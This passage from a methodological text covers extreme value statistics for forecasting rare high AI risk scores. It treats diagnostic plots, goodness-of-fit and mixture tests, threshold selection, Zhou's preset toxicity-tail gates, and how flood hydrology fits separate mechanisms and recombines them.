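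This plot can be hard to read. In Belzile and Davison's main dataset, 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova in Italy, the mean excess seems to settle down above about 50 mm. But an automatic method that fits a straight line to the plot chose the lowest available threshold, 13.6 mm, even though its line ran below every point above 40 mm.

A Hill plot shows the Hill estimate of ξ against k. The plot is level for one exact power law and drifts from one level to another for a mixture of two power laws. For exp(ψ), the Hill plot is the mean excess plot of ψ with k on the horizontal axis. If the scores don't follow a power law, the plot drifts even with one mechanism. For example, with a single exponential tail, S(x) = exp(−x), the estimate tends to 0.32 for the top 10% of scores, 0.18 for the top 1% and 0.13 for the top 0.1%.

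Hill plots are also rough. Neighbouring estimates share nearly all of their scores, so random wandering can look like a trend. Belzile and Davison recommend putting k on a logarithmic axis and perhaps smoothing the curve. Reducing the estimator's bias can also help. In the car insurance claims that Beirlant and colleagues studied, it made two levels of ξ visible.

Next, the evaluator can fit a generalized Pareto distribution above each of several thresholds and plot the estimates of ξ. If the distribution holds above a threshold u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). The plot should therefore stay level, apart from noise. A mixture of two exponential mechanisms instead produces a hump, because each mechanism has a ξ of zero but the mixture looks heavy-tailed near the crossover. In the example, ξ rises from 0.07 to 0.14 and then falls to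 zero. An evaluator who sees only the rising side could mistake the mixture for a single tail slowly approaching its limit. A level plot isn't proof of a good fit, so Belzile and Davison advise checking the fit of the upper tail separately.

All of these plots reuse the highest scores at every threshold, so one unusual score affects many points. The evaluator can avoid this by estimating the hazard rate in separate bands. For the band from a to b, she counts the scores inside it and divides by a total over all inputs that score above a. Each input that scores above b adds b − a to the total, and each input that scores within the band adds its excess over a. One exponential mechanism gives the same rate in every band. In the example, the rate falls from 1 to 0.4 and levels off. The hazard rate of a single power law also falls, but it keeps falling towards zero. An estimate based on d scores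 has a relative error of about 1/√d, so the rate from a band with nine scores is typically off by about a third.

The last plot shows the forecast against k. Belzile and Davison argue that a stable forecast matters more than a stable estimate of ξ, which is rarely of interest on its own. In the Padova data, the maximum likelihood estimates of ξ varied considerably with the threshold, but the forecasts of the 100-year rainfall hardly changed. Forecasts from Weissman's formula rose steadily as k grew, because the Hill estimates were too high. A drifting forecast can therefore come from the wrong tail model as well as from a mixture, and the direction of the drift helps narrow down the cause. When an evaluator fits an exponential tail and reduces k, the forecast tends to rise if the true tail is heavier than exponential or if a heavier mechanism is taking over. It tends to fall if the true tail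 is lighter.

### The inputs behind the top scores

The evaluator can also read the prompts with the highest scores and compare their topic, language or source with those of the whole evaluation set. Suppose 1% of the prompts contain code. If code were unrelated to the score, three or more of the top ten would contain code in only about one in 9,000 evaluations.

In a secondary experiment with language models, Zhou's risk score was the average improbability of each word or word fragment in a model's answer, as judged by another language model. A formal test rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for every model at all three thresholds. Zhou attributes this to a tail that mixes different kinds of text. The high-scoring answers that Zhou prints include one that ends in a stray marker, one with JavaScript in the middle of a newsletter, and one with strange instructions about fonts. Three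 selected answers are only suggestive, but they point to a cause that the scores alone could not have revealed.

A label can be common among the top scores without marking a separate mechanism. For instance, long and short prompts might fail through the same mechanism, with long ones scoring higher. A labelled group is a problem for the forecast mainly when its scores rise faster with depth than the other scores do. The evaluator should choose the labels before she sees the scores, or confirm a promising one on new inputs. If she tries 100 irrelevant labels, about five will pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

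### The same mixture at two sample sizes

Whether these checks work depends heavily on the size of the evaluation set. The next table shows the results of two of them on the example, with 1,000 and 100,000 inputs. The forecasts come from an exponential fit to the excesses and are for the one-in-ten-million score, whose true value is 28.8. The ranges show one approximate standard error.

| Scores used | Mean excess, 1,000 inputs | Forecast, 1,000 inputs | Mean excess, 100,000 inputs | Forecast, 100,000 inputs |
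|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.06 ± 0.11 | 17 ± 2 | 1.06 ± 0.01 | 17.0 ± 0.2 |
| Top 1% | 1.22 ± 0.45 | 19 ± 5 | 1.22 ± 0.05 | 18.9 ± 0.5 |
| Top 0.1% | One score | None | 1.73 ± 0.20 | 23.5 ± 1.9 |
| Top 0.01% | No scores | None | 2.38 ± 0.77 | 28 ± 5 |

With 100,000 inputs, the mean excess clearly rises and the forecast climbs as k falls, so the evaluator can tell that the forecast from the top 10% of scores is wrong, even though it has by far the smallest standard error. With 1,000 inputs, the two mean excesses agree within their errors, as do the two forecasts, so neither check reveals a problem. A straight line also fits the plot of log survival well. Yet inputs that score above 18.9 are about 50 times as common as the forecast from the top 1% implies.

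The small sample contains about ten rare inputs, but they are hard to find because most have ordinary scores. If the evaluator had a label that identified them, she could compare their average score, about 2.5, with the average of about 1 for the rest. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this difference about 90% of the time. A good label can therefore help more than collecting a hundred times as many inputs.

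The shape estimates are less useful, even in the larger sample. At the top 1%, ξ would be about 0.14 with a standard error of 0.04, which shows that the tail is not exponential. But ξ falls back towards zero where only ten scores remain and the standard error is about 0.3, so the evaluator would probably conclude that the scores have a single, moderately heavy tail.

### Testing the fit of one tail

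The Anderson–Darling test measures how far the excesses depart from a fitted generalized Pareto distribution. Let $z_{(i)}$ be the share of the fitted distribution that lies below the i-th smallest of the k excesses. If the fit is good, these shares spread out roughly evenly between 0 and 1. The statistic is

$$A^2=-k-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(2i-1)\left[\log z_{(i)}+\log\left(1-z_{(k+1-i)}\right)\right],$$

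and the logarithms give extra weight to discrepancies at the two ends. Because the evaluator has estimated σ and ξ from the same excesses, she needs critical values that allow for this. She can get them by simulating samples from the fitted distribution and refitting each one.

Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, measured how often the test detects a mixture. For each setting, they simulated 10,000 samples in which, on average, half of the excesses came from each of two generalized Pareto distributions of scale 1. The table shows how often the test rejected a single distribution at the 5% level.

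| Shapes in the mixture | 50 excesses | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 and 0.4 | 19% | 24% | 45% | 80% |
| −0.25 and 0.25 | 6% | 11% | 17% | 33% |
| 0 and 0.4 | 7% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| 0.25 only (no mixture) | 7% | 5% | 7% | 6% |

When the two components have shapes of −0.4 and 0.4, the test usually misses the mixture with 50 excesses and usually detects it with 400. With shapes of 0 and 0.4, the test rejects only slightly more often than its false alarm rate even with 400 excesses, although only one component has a power-law tail. A pass is therefore weak evidence against a mixture. A rejection doesn't establish that there is one, because with 400 values the test also rejected 98% of samples from a single lognormal distribution and every sample from a single gamma distribution. A rejection could also mean that the threshold is too low or that the grader rounds its scores.

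### Comparing one mechanism with two

A more direct approach is to fit both explanations to the same excesses. For two exponential mechanisms, the share of excesses larger than y is

$$(1-w)e^{-\lambda_1y}+we^{-\lambda_2y},$$

where w is the second mechanism's share of the excesses. The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood over a single exponential. The mixture has two extra parameters, so an evaluator might compare the statistic with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose 5% critical value is 6.0.

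That comparison is invalid. The chi-squared result relies on the log-likelihood being approximately quadratic around one true set of parameters, none of which is at the edge of its allowed range. If there is only one mechanism, w is zero, which is the edge of its range. λ₂ then has no effect on the data, so its estimate has no true value to approach.

The edge alone would be manageable. When one parameter is at the edge of its range and the model is otherwise well behaved, the standard limit is zero in half of all samples and chi-squared with one degree of freedom in the rest (*Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, 2022). This lowers the 5% critical value from 3.84 to 2.71. The missing value of λ₂ is a harder problem. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) recounts several attempts to solve it for normal distributions, including an early conjecture that the chi-squared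 distribution was right but needed twice as many degrees of freedom. If each normal component has its own variance, the likelihood has no maximum, because one component can shrink onto a single observation and raise the likelihood without limit.

The evaluator can estimate the p-value by simulation instead of using a formula. She fits the one-mechanism model, simulates perhaps 1,000 samples of the same size from it, and fits both models to each. The p-value is the share of simulated samples with a likelihood ratio at least as large as the real sample's. She should use a generalized Pareto distribution as the one-mechanism model, because with an exponential the test could mistake a single heavy tail for a mixture. She should also start the mixture fit from several initial values, since its likelihood can have more than one peak.

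Information criteria are quicker. With 100 excesses, two extra parameters must raise the log-likelihood by more than 2 to be preferred under the Akaike criterion, and by more than 4.6 under the Bayesian one. These penalties come from the same kind of approximation as the chi-squared result, so they can rank models but don't give a known false alarm rate. Belzile and Davison also warn against using information criteria or likelihood ratios to compare thresholds, because each threshold leaves a different set of excesses. A valid alternative is to fit all the excesses above the lowest threshold and test whether ξ is the same in every band of scores. In Bader and colleagues' simulations, a test of this kind detected the mixture with shapes −0.4 and 0.4 in 64% of samples of 400, but the one with shapes 0 and 0.4 in only 12%.

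### Automatic threshold selection

Software can run such checks at many thresholds and choose one. Németh and Zempléni describe two ways to choose k for the Hill estimator. The double bootstrap finds the best k in random resamples of two smaller sizes, then uses how the best k changes between those sizes to estimate it for the full sample. The other method chooses the k for which the fitted power law comes closest to the observed high scores. It is faster but can be badly biased. When the true ξ was 1, its average estimate was 0.85 with 500 observations and 0.86 with 10,000.

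*Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) gives a method for choosing the threshold for a generalized Pareto fit. The method resamples the excesses over each candidate threshold, refits the distribution and measures the average distance between fitted and observed scores. It selects the threshold with the smallest distance and carries the uncertainty about that choice into the forecast.

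Belzile and Davison found that no method was best for every distribution. On the Padova data, the generalized Pareto methods gave thresholds from 13.6 to 53.1 mm but similar 100-year forecasts, between 108 and 125 mm. Forecasts from the power-law methods ranged from 48 to 348 mm.

Many of the automatic methods chose the lowest threshold available. This is a serious weakness for a mixture because a low threshold brings in mostly common scores. In the example with 100,000 inputs, it would lead to the precise but wrong forecast of 17.0. A method that can reject every threshold offers some protection. Bader and colleagues tested 37 thresholds at each of 720 rainfall stations in the western United States, and their preferred rule rejected all 37 at 348 stations. The rule's formal guarantee requires independent tests, and these tests are not independent because their sets of excesses overlap. Even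 so, the rule's error rates in their simulations were close to the intended ones.

### Forecasting the evaluation set's own larger part

An evaluator can also test the forecast directly by using a small random part of the evaluation set to forecast the highest scores in the rest, and repeating this with many random splits. If the tail is straight and has one mechanism, the errors should match the rank error already worked out for that k and that ratio of sizes. In a mixture, the forecasts tend to be too low, or they form two clusters, a high one when the small part contains a high-scoring rare input and a low one when it doesn't.

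Schwarzer and Niekum used such splits both to train models and to measure forecast errors. In one experiment, they took sets of 2,300 real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each prompt by the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. They fitted a line to the top 50 scores among 250 prompts and extended it to the other 2,050. In one set, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast probability was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The forecast was too low on toxic prompts for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. A back-test like this shows that the line fails but not why, because a smoothly bending tail and a second mechanism can both produce low forecasts.

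Repeated splits are not independent tests, because with these sizes the highest score overall falls in the larger part in 89% of splits, and most of the errors are therefore measured against the same target. The evaluator can get more information by also checking lower ranks. For example, the tenth-highest of 2,050 scores tests the forecast for about 205 inputs. If the forecast gets steadily worse at higher ranks, the line is probably missing a bend.

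A back-test checks forecasts only at rarities that the evaluation set reaches. In the example mixture, splitting 100,000 inputs into 1,000 and 99,000 would reveal the problem, because an exponential fit to the top ten scores of the small part gives an average forecast of 13.2 for the one-in-99,000 score, and the true score is 17.3. If the evaluator had only 1,000 inputs and split them into 100 and 900, the average forecast would be 7.1 and the true score 7.4. She would see no problem, although the forecast for one in ten million would still be about ten points too low.

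### Zhou's preset checks on toxicity scores

Zhou tested whether the shape of a model's toxicity tail gives information that simpler statistics miss. The test used four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Each model completed 30,000 prompts from a public collection, and the Detoxify classifier estimated the probability that each completion was toxic. Zhou looked for two models with nearly equal average toxicity and severity in the worst tenth of completions, but different values of the tail shape ξ.

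Before these runs, Zhou fixed five conditions, or gates, that a pair of models had to meet:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal averages | The 95% interval for the difference in mean logit lies within ±0.10 |
| Equal severity | The 95% interval for the difference in the average of the worst tenth lies within ±0.20 |
| Sample size | At least 500 excesses for each model |
| Fit | The Anderson–Darling test does not reject either model at the 5% level |
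| Stability | ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points |

A pair that passed all five would count as different only if the 95% intervals for ξ did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

The sample-size gate caught the first false positive. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to Qwen's internal representation of its input, and the estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 for the normal model to 0.97. Each estimate used only 100 excesses, but the Anderson–Darling test accepted both fits. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, and the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

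The required sample size follows from the standard error of ξ. With n excesses per model, the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)√(2/n). To detect a true difference Δ with 80% probability at the 5% level, an evaluator needs

$$n\ge\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2(1+\xi)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For ξ near zero and Δ = 0.10, the formula gives about 1,570 excesses per model, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is at the top 5%. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many. The requirement also grows with ξ and is 3.6 times as large at ξ = 0.9. Zhou's rule is stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with 1,500 excesses, the rule detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of cases but a difference of 0.10 in less than half.

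The second false positive arose because probabilities cannot exceed 1. With the threshold at the top 5%, the four estimates of ξ ran from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean very heavy tails, but the Anderson–Darling test rejected three of the four fits. At the top 1%, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo was −1.01. A ξ of −1 describes scores spread evenly up to a fixed limit, and 14% of Mistral-Nemo's scores above that threshold were above 0.9. Zhou prints three of its completions, all scoring between 0.995 and 0.998: a fictional threat, a rant about football and a quoted argument.

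On the logit scale, with the threshold at the top 1%, the estimates ranged from −0.18 to about zero, and all four models passed the fit test. Zhou attributes the earlier heavy tails to the ceiling. The scale probably also contributed, because a small probability is approximately the exponential of its logit. An exponential tail in logits with a mean excess of 1 therefore looks like a power law with ξ = 1 until the probabilities approach 1.

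The third failed the stability gate. Zhou compared the models on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the other four gates, with a difference of 0.139 and intervals that did not overlap. No pair passed at any other threshold, and Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 when the threshold moved. An evaluator who had looked only at the 97th percentile would have reported a difference.

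This gate may be too strict, however. Raising the threshold from the 97th to the 99th percentile reduces the number of excesses from 900 to 300. Even for an exact generalized Pareto tail with ξ near zero, noise alone would change the estimate of ξ by more than 0.05 about 30% of the time. Because both models must pass, the gate would reject roughly half of all pairs with stable tails. Zhou acknowledges that the tolerance has no theoretical basis.

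In the final comparison, at the 99th percentile, only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B were close enough in average and severity to qualify. Their shapes differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. The negative result therefore comes from one pair and does not rule out a real difference. Zhou also lists as limitations that the study used one set of prompts and two kinds of score, and that its final scale and threshold differed from the original plan. Most importantly, the protocol has rejected false positives but has not yet confirmed a true difference on real data. An evaluator can use it to avoid reporting noise, but cannot yet tell how often it would miss a real change in the tail.

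### A mechanism with no inputs in the sample

None of these checks can detect a second mechanism if the evaluation set contains no inputs from it. In the earlier example, where one prompt in a million is adversarial, this happens in 99% of evaluations. The plots, p-values and back-tests then have the same distribution as they would if adversarial prompts did not exist. Splitting the set by label doesn't help, because every group contains only ordinary scores.

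## Fitting each mechanism separately, as flood hydrology does

An evaluator who knows which mechanism produced each score can fit each mechanism separately and combine the fits, rather than infer the mixture from the shape of the tail. Hydrologists do this for rivers whose floods have more than one cause. They forecast quantities such as the 100-year flood, the level that a year's highest flow has a 1% chance of exceeding. This corresponds to a one-in-100 score, with years in place of inputs. Many river records cover only a few decades, so hydrologists, like AI evaluators, extrapolate from very few extremes.

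### Why floods are mixed

In the mountains of the western United States, a river can flood because snow melts, heavy rain falls, or rain falls on snow and melts it faster. These kinds of flood have different tails. Snow can melt only as fast as the available energy allows, so snowmelt floods tend to have a ceiling. In *Diverse Physical Processes Drive Upper-Tail Flood Quantiles in the US Mountain West*, Yu, Wright and Davenport fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to each kind of flood in 308 watersheds. The shape parameter ξ was generally negative for snowmelt floods and positive for rain floods. The region's largest snowmelt floods were about a quarter the size of its largest floods involving rain.

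The causes of floods differ in other regions. Both hurricanes and ordinary storms flood rivers along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. *Evaluation of mixed-population flood-frequency analysis* (2001) adds a third kind of flood, from ice-jam releases, and reports that a single distribution poorly fitted a record containing all three kinds. In Arizona, *Hydroclimatology of flow events in the Gila River Basin* grouped floods by the weather that produced them. Floods from frontal rain and tropical storms tended to be larger than the overall average, and snowmelt floods smaller.

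### What the US guidelines advise

US federal agencies share guidelines for estimating flood frequencies. Bulletin 17B (1982) and its successor, Bulletin 17C (*Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency*), both recommend fitting one distribution, the log-Pearson type III, to the highest flow of each year. One of its three parameters, the skew, affects the tail much as ξ does.

Both groups allow an exception for mixed records. When floods have distinct and generally independent causes, they advise that "it may be more reliable to segregate the flood data by cause", fit a curve to each kind of flood and combine the curves. They advise against splitting the record by calendar period unless different weather clearly causes the floods in each period. If hydrologists cannot separate the floods by "an objective and hydrologically meaningful criterion", the default in both editions is that "the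 record shall be treated as coming from one population."

That default determines which calculation to do, but it isn't evidence that the record has only one mechanism. If the record is mixed, a single fit still has all the errors that a mixture causes.

There is little guidance on how to split a record. In 1982, the working group listed mixed distributions among the subjects that needed more study. Bulletin 17C cites several published procedures but adds, "The Work Group did not conduct an evaluation of these procedures." It also warns that some sites have too few data. *Accounting for mixed populations in flood frequency analysis* (Barth, Villarini and White, 2019) notes that both the 1982 guidance and Bulletin 17C recognize the difficulty, which affects rivers across the western United States. *Addressing Mixed Populations in Flood Frequency Analyses* (Breverman, Bartles and colleagues)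 says there is still no quantitative federal guidance on classifying floods or using their types in a forecast. A single fit remains the norm, and *Flow Frequency Mixed-Population Analysis* (Christensen and Hayes) says that most studies can fit one log-Pearson distribution to all the annual peaks at a site.

### Classifying events by cause

The classification has to use information other than the size of the flood. A hydrologist who put the ten largest floods in one class and the rest in another would get two different distributions even if every flood had the same mechanism.

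Yu and colleagues used rainfall and simulated snow data for the eight days before each flood:

| Class | Rainfall | Snowmelt |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | More than 10 mm | Less than 5 mm |
| Snowmelt | Less than 5 mm | More than 10 mm |
| Rain on snow | More than 5 mm | More than 5 mm |

They also required at least seven days between events, so that one storm would not count as several floods.

Breverman and colleagues classified floods on the Lehigh River in Pennsylvania by cause. They attributed a flood to a tropical cyclone if the storm or its remnants had passed within 250 km of the gauge during a set number of days around the flood. They attributed it to rain on snow if the snowpack had lost more than 10 mm of water, and classified the remaining floods as rain. To check the rules, they compared the results with published descriptions of storms from 1958 to 2018. The rules identified every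 tropical cyclone flood but sometimes confused rain with rain on snow, probably because one of the snow datasets was coarse.

An AI evaluator can follow the same steps with labels such as a prompt's language, its source or whether it contains machine-optimized text. She should again choose the labels before seeing the scores, and check a sample of them by hand. She can then fit each class with peaks over threshold or another suitable method.

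### Recombining the fits

The correct formula depends on whether the data are yearly maxima or individual events. For yearly maxima, let $F_j(x)$ be the probability that the year's highest flood of kind j is no larger than x. The highest flood of any kind is no larger than x only if this holds for every kind. If the maxima of the different kinds are independent within a year,

$$F(x)=\prod_j F_j(x).$$

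Suppose rain and snowmelt each have a 1% chance per year of producing a flood above some level. If the two are independent, the chance that neither does so in a given year is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the chance of at least one such flood is 1.99%. The 100-year flood for each mechanism alone is therefore roughly the river's 50-year flood.

The two kinds of flood may not be independent, for instance if wet winters bring both heavy rain and deep snow. The combined chance is 1% if they always exceed the level in the same years, and 2% if they never exceed it in the same year. With two mechanisms, dependence can therefore make the product formula too high by at most a factor of two, or slightly too low. This error is small compared with most errors in extrapolating a tail.

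Peaks over threshold uses individual events, which may occur several times a year or not at all. Let $\lambda_j$ be the average number of events of kind j per year and $S_j(x)$ the share of them that exceed x. The expected number of events above x per year is

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_j\lambda_j S_j(x).$$

This formula doesn't assume that events are independent, because expected numbers add even when they aren't. The hydrologist needs that assumption only to convert the expected number into the probability of a year without any such event. If events arrive independently at random, as in a Poisson process, that probability is $e^{-\Lambda(x)}$. This equals the product of the factors $\exp(-\lambda_jS_j(x))$ for the separate kinds, so the two approaches agree in this case.

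For AI inputs, each of which belongs to one class, the equivalent of the rates is the share $w_j$ of inputs in each class:

$$S(x)=\sum_j w_jS_j(x).$$

Evaluators need to avoid multiplying the two classes' distributions here, because the product would be right only if every input could fail through both mechanisms independently. In the earlier exponential mixture, the common mechanism has rate 1, and the rare one has rate 0.5 and affects one input in 1,000. Multiplying their distributions drops the one-in-1,000 weight and gives a one-in-100-million score of 36.8 instead of the true 23.0.

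### How much separate fits change the forecast

Of the 308 watersheds that Yu and colleagues studied, 281 had enough floods of at least two kinds to fit them separately, and 199 had enough of all three. The researchers compared the recombined fit with a single generalized Pareto fit to the largest floods of any kind. For the 10-year flood, the two usually differed by less than 5%. For the 200-year flood, they differed much more:

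| Recombined 200-year flood compared with the single fit | Watersheds |
|---|---|
| More than 5% higher | 57% |
| Within 5% | 28% |
| More than 5% lower | 15% |

The paper also puts the increase at 50 to 150% for "most watersheds". Both figures can be right only if nearly all of the watersheds in the first row had increases that large. On the Gallatin River in Montana, the recombined fit implies that a flow of 300 cubic meters per second occurs about once in 70 years, while the single fit implies less than once in 500 years. The two curves are close up to about the 10- or 20-year flood, so someone checking them against frequent floods would not have seen the difference.

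The decreases have a different cause. In those watersheds, the single fit generally had a larger ξ than any of the separate fits, because pooling different types of flood made the tail look heavier than that of any one type. The same effect can make a mixture of light-tailed AI failure mechanisms resemble a power law.

Other studies also found mostly higher forecasts. Mtiraoui's *Mixture distributions and spatial scale effects on flood hydrology* analyzed rivers in British Columbia, the Gila in Arizona and the Tees in England, and found that mixtures gave much more cautious design floods than single distributions did. Mtiraoui's earlier work with Alila (2002) found that mixtures also fitted flood data better. Breverman and colleagues generally got higher forecasts on the Lehigh after separating the floods by mechanism, although the results varied across the watershed.

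These comparisons show that the forecasts change, but not that they become more accurate, because nobody knows a river's true 200-year flood. Yu and colleagues had only 20 to 41 floods of each kind per site and advise against using their estimates for decisions. Simulations can test accuracy, because the researcher chooses the true distribution.

In *Flood Typing and Mixed Population Study*, Awasthi and Archfield (2025) used simulated floods to compare a single distribution with four methods designed for mixtures: local polynomial regression, a mixture distribution, a method based on mixture moments, and a Monte Carlo model. The floods came from two populations whose means were either similar or different and whose variances were either low or high.

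| Means | Variances | Most accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Low | Single distribution |
| Similar | High | Mixture distribution |
| Different | Low | Mixture distribution |
| Different | High | Mixture distribution |

The single distribution probably did better in the first case because the populations were so alike that the mixture's extra parameters added noise without removing much bias. But the report gives no error sizes, and at one point it describes this case as having high variance. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about how different two mechanisms must be before separate fits are more accurate.

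Mtiraoui's simulations show that other models can outperform a mixture model even when the data come from a mixture. For strongly skewed, heavy-tailed floods like those in Arizona, a mixture of two lognormals and the flexible Wakeby distribution both did well. For the less skewed floods typical of British Columbia, whose distribution had two peaks, a plain Gumbel distribution and a nonparametric method did better than the mixture.

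### Fitting two mechanisms without labels

Hydrologists sometimes fit a mixture to yearly maxima without classifying the floods. The two-component extreme value distribution, which Rossi, Fiorentino and Versace introduced in 1984, assumes that each of two mechanisms produces a random number of floods per year, with mean $\lambda_i$, and that flood sizes are exponential with mean $\theta_i$. The probability that the year's highest flood is no larger than x is then

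$$F(x)=\exp\left(-\lambda_1e^{-x/\theta_1}-\lambda_2e^{-x/\theta_2}\right).$$

The sum in the exponent is the expected number of floods above x, so this is the Poisson formula with exponential tails. The same distribution describes the highest of N scores in the AI example, with $\lambda_1=0.999N$, $\theta_1=1$, $\lambda_2=0.001N$ and $\theta_2=2$. The mechanism with the larger θ determines the far tail.

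The four parameters can be hard to estimate from one river's record. If one mechanism produced all the yearly maxima, the data contain almost no information about the other. If the two mechanisms are identical, one mechanism fits the data as well as two. Rossi and colleagues warned that estimates from a single record are very uncertain, especially for the mechanism behind the outliers.

Totaro, Kuczera and Iacobellis, in *Goodness-of-fit, identifiability and extrapolation* (2024), examined this problem at 31 sites in eastern Australia with 70 to 101 years of data. They used a Bayesian method that finds the range of parameter values compatible with the record, so a poorly identified mechanism has a very wide range. At every site, they could identify the mechanism that determines the far tail, but the other mechanism's parameters were often very uncertain. When they split three of the records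 into halves and quarters, about 20 years of data were still enough to identify the mechanism that determines the far tail.

This encouraging result depended on the far-tail mechanism being common. Totaro and colleagues estimated that it produced more than half of the yearly maxima at all but four sites. At all but two, it accounted for over 90% of the expected floods above the level exceeded in one year out of five. They caution that in other regions it may produce only a minority of the maxima.

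An AI evaluator is more likely to face the unfavorable case. In the exponential example, on average only one of the ten highest scores among 100,000 comes from the rare mechanism, so a fit to unlabelled scores would use very little data from the mechanism that determines the answer.

Totaro and colleagues also found that the two-component fit's 95% intervals for the 50- and 100-year floods were about half as wide as those from a log-Pearson fit that excluded unusually low floods. But at five sites, four or more observations fell outside the two-component fit's intervals, while no site had more than three outside the log-Pearson fit's intervals. On the Boorowa River, the three highest floods were well above the two-component fit's upper limit. The narrow intervals come largely from assuming exponential tails, just as fixing ξ at zero narrows a generalized Pareto forecast.

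### When splitting leaves too few events

Splitting a record can leave too few events in a class to fit. If 40 yearly maxima include 30 rain floods and 10 snowmelt floods, the snowmelt fit has only 10 values. Yu and colleagues left out any kind of flood with fewer than 20 events, which excluded rain-on-snow floods at 27 sites. They acknowledge that this could discard an exceptionally large flood of a rare kind. An AI evaluator who dropped small classes would run the same risk with rare kinds of failure.

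Part of the shortage comes from using yearly maxima. If a year's largest rain flood exceeds its largest snowmelt flood, the snowmelt flood is left out. *Characterisation of seasonal flood types according to timescales in mixed probability distributions* (2016) proposes a way to reconstruct the missing information for winter floods and for short and long summer floods. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by searching the daily record for the largest events of each kind. This gave them about 36 events per class on average, almost as many as the 37 in their single fit. But the extra events are smaller, so they may fall below the range where the generalized Pareto approximation is good.

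Hydrologists also borrow information from other rivers. Bulletin 17B combines a site's own skew G with a regional value $G_R$ from many sites, giving more weight to the more precise one. With V and $V_R$ for their mean squared errors,

$$G_w=\frac{V_R\,G+V\,G_R}{V_R+V}.$$

The national map of regional skews has a mean squared error of 0.302. For a skew near zero, an estimate from 20 years of data at a site has an error of 0.244, so it gets 55% of the weight and the map value gets the rest. With 100 years of data, the site estimate's error falls to 0.054 and its weight rises to 85%. If the hydrologist fits each kind of flood separately, the regional values for each fit must also come from floods of that kind. Both editions of the guidelines forbid using a general regional skew for a single kind of flood.

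Evaluators could pool estimates of ξ across models in the same way. An estimate of ξ from ten excesses has a standard error of about 0.3. If an estimate from earlier models for the same class of prompts has a standard error of 0.1, the new model's own estimate should get only 10% of the weight. Pooling helps only if ξ for that class stays similar from one model to the next, and a new safeguard might change it.

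Floods from before the gauge was installed are another source of data. Letters, newspapers, marks on bridges and deposits of sediment can show how high a river rose. On Plum Creek in Colorado, a flood in June 1965 reached 154,000 cubic feet per second, while the second-largest flow in the 48-year gauge record was 4,430. From the gauge alone, a hydrologist would treat the 1965 flood as roughly a one-in-49-year event. Historical and geological evidence suggests it was the largest in more than 900 years.

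The absence of large floods is also informative. Suppose that any flood above a level T would have left evidence, and that k such floods, of sizes $x_1$ to $x_k$, occurred in h years. With f for the probability density of the yearly maximum, these years contribute

$$F(T)^{h-k}\prod_{i=1}^{k}f(x_i)$$

to the likelihood. On the North Platte River in Wyoming, river terraces show that no flood has exceeded 45,000 cubic feet per second in 7,000 years, although the largest in the gauge record was only 20,000. A fit that predicts such a flood every few centuries would therefore be hard to defend.

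For AI systems, the incident logs of earlier models could serve this purpose if the developer knows how severe a failure had to be for someone to notice and record it. Bulletin 17C warns against starting the historical period at the first known flood, because this makes the period too short and floods look too frequent. An evaluator who starts counting queries at the first recorded incident would overestimate the failure rate for the same reason.

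Unlike hydrologists, who have to wait for more hurricanes, AI evaluators can often collect or write another thousand prompts of a rare kind and score them.

### A separate fit for AI scores

In the exponential mixture, a straight line put the one-in-100-million score at 19.4, when the true value was 23.0. Suppose that the evaluator can recognize the rare prompts and scores 1,000 of them separately. The top 100 lie above about 4.6 and exceed it by 2.0 on average. An exponential fit to these excesses gives

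$$S_1(x)=0.1\,e^{-(x-4.6)/2}.$$

From usage data, she estimates that one prompt in 1,000 belongs to this class. Her ordinary evaluation set gives the common mechanism a rate of 1. The combined forecast solves

$$0.999\,e^{-x}+0.001\times0.1\,e^{-(x-4.6)/2}=10^{-8},$$

which gives x = 23.0. At that score, the common mechanism contributes only about 1% of the total, so even a poor fit to it would hardly affect the answer.

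Scoring the rare class separately also shortens the extrapolation. Only 100,000 of every 100 million deployment inputs are rare, so the evaluator needs to estimate the score that about one in 100,000 rare inputs reaches. With 1,000 rare prompts, she extrapolates by a factor of 100. She would have to score about a million inputs to find that many in an ordinary evaluation.

The forecast still has sampling error, and the next table gives its approximate standard error when the evaluator fits the top tenth of the rare scores. With ten scores, the standard error for an estimated shape is only a rough guide.

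| Rare prompts scored | Scores fitted | Standard error, ξ fixed at 0 | Standard error, ξ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 | About 22 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

Scoring more prompts does not reduce the error in the class's weight. When the rare mechanism dominates, the forecast is approximately 2 log(en), where e is the weight, so multiplying e by ten adds 2 log 10 = 4.6. If the evaluator puts the weight at one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, she forecasts 27.6. If she puts it at one in 10,000, the rare mechanism's own one-in-100-million score falls by 4.6 to 18.4. The common mechanism then matters as well, and the combined forecast is 19.4, which is no better than the straight line's even though the fit to the rare scores is perfect.

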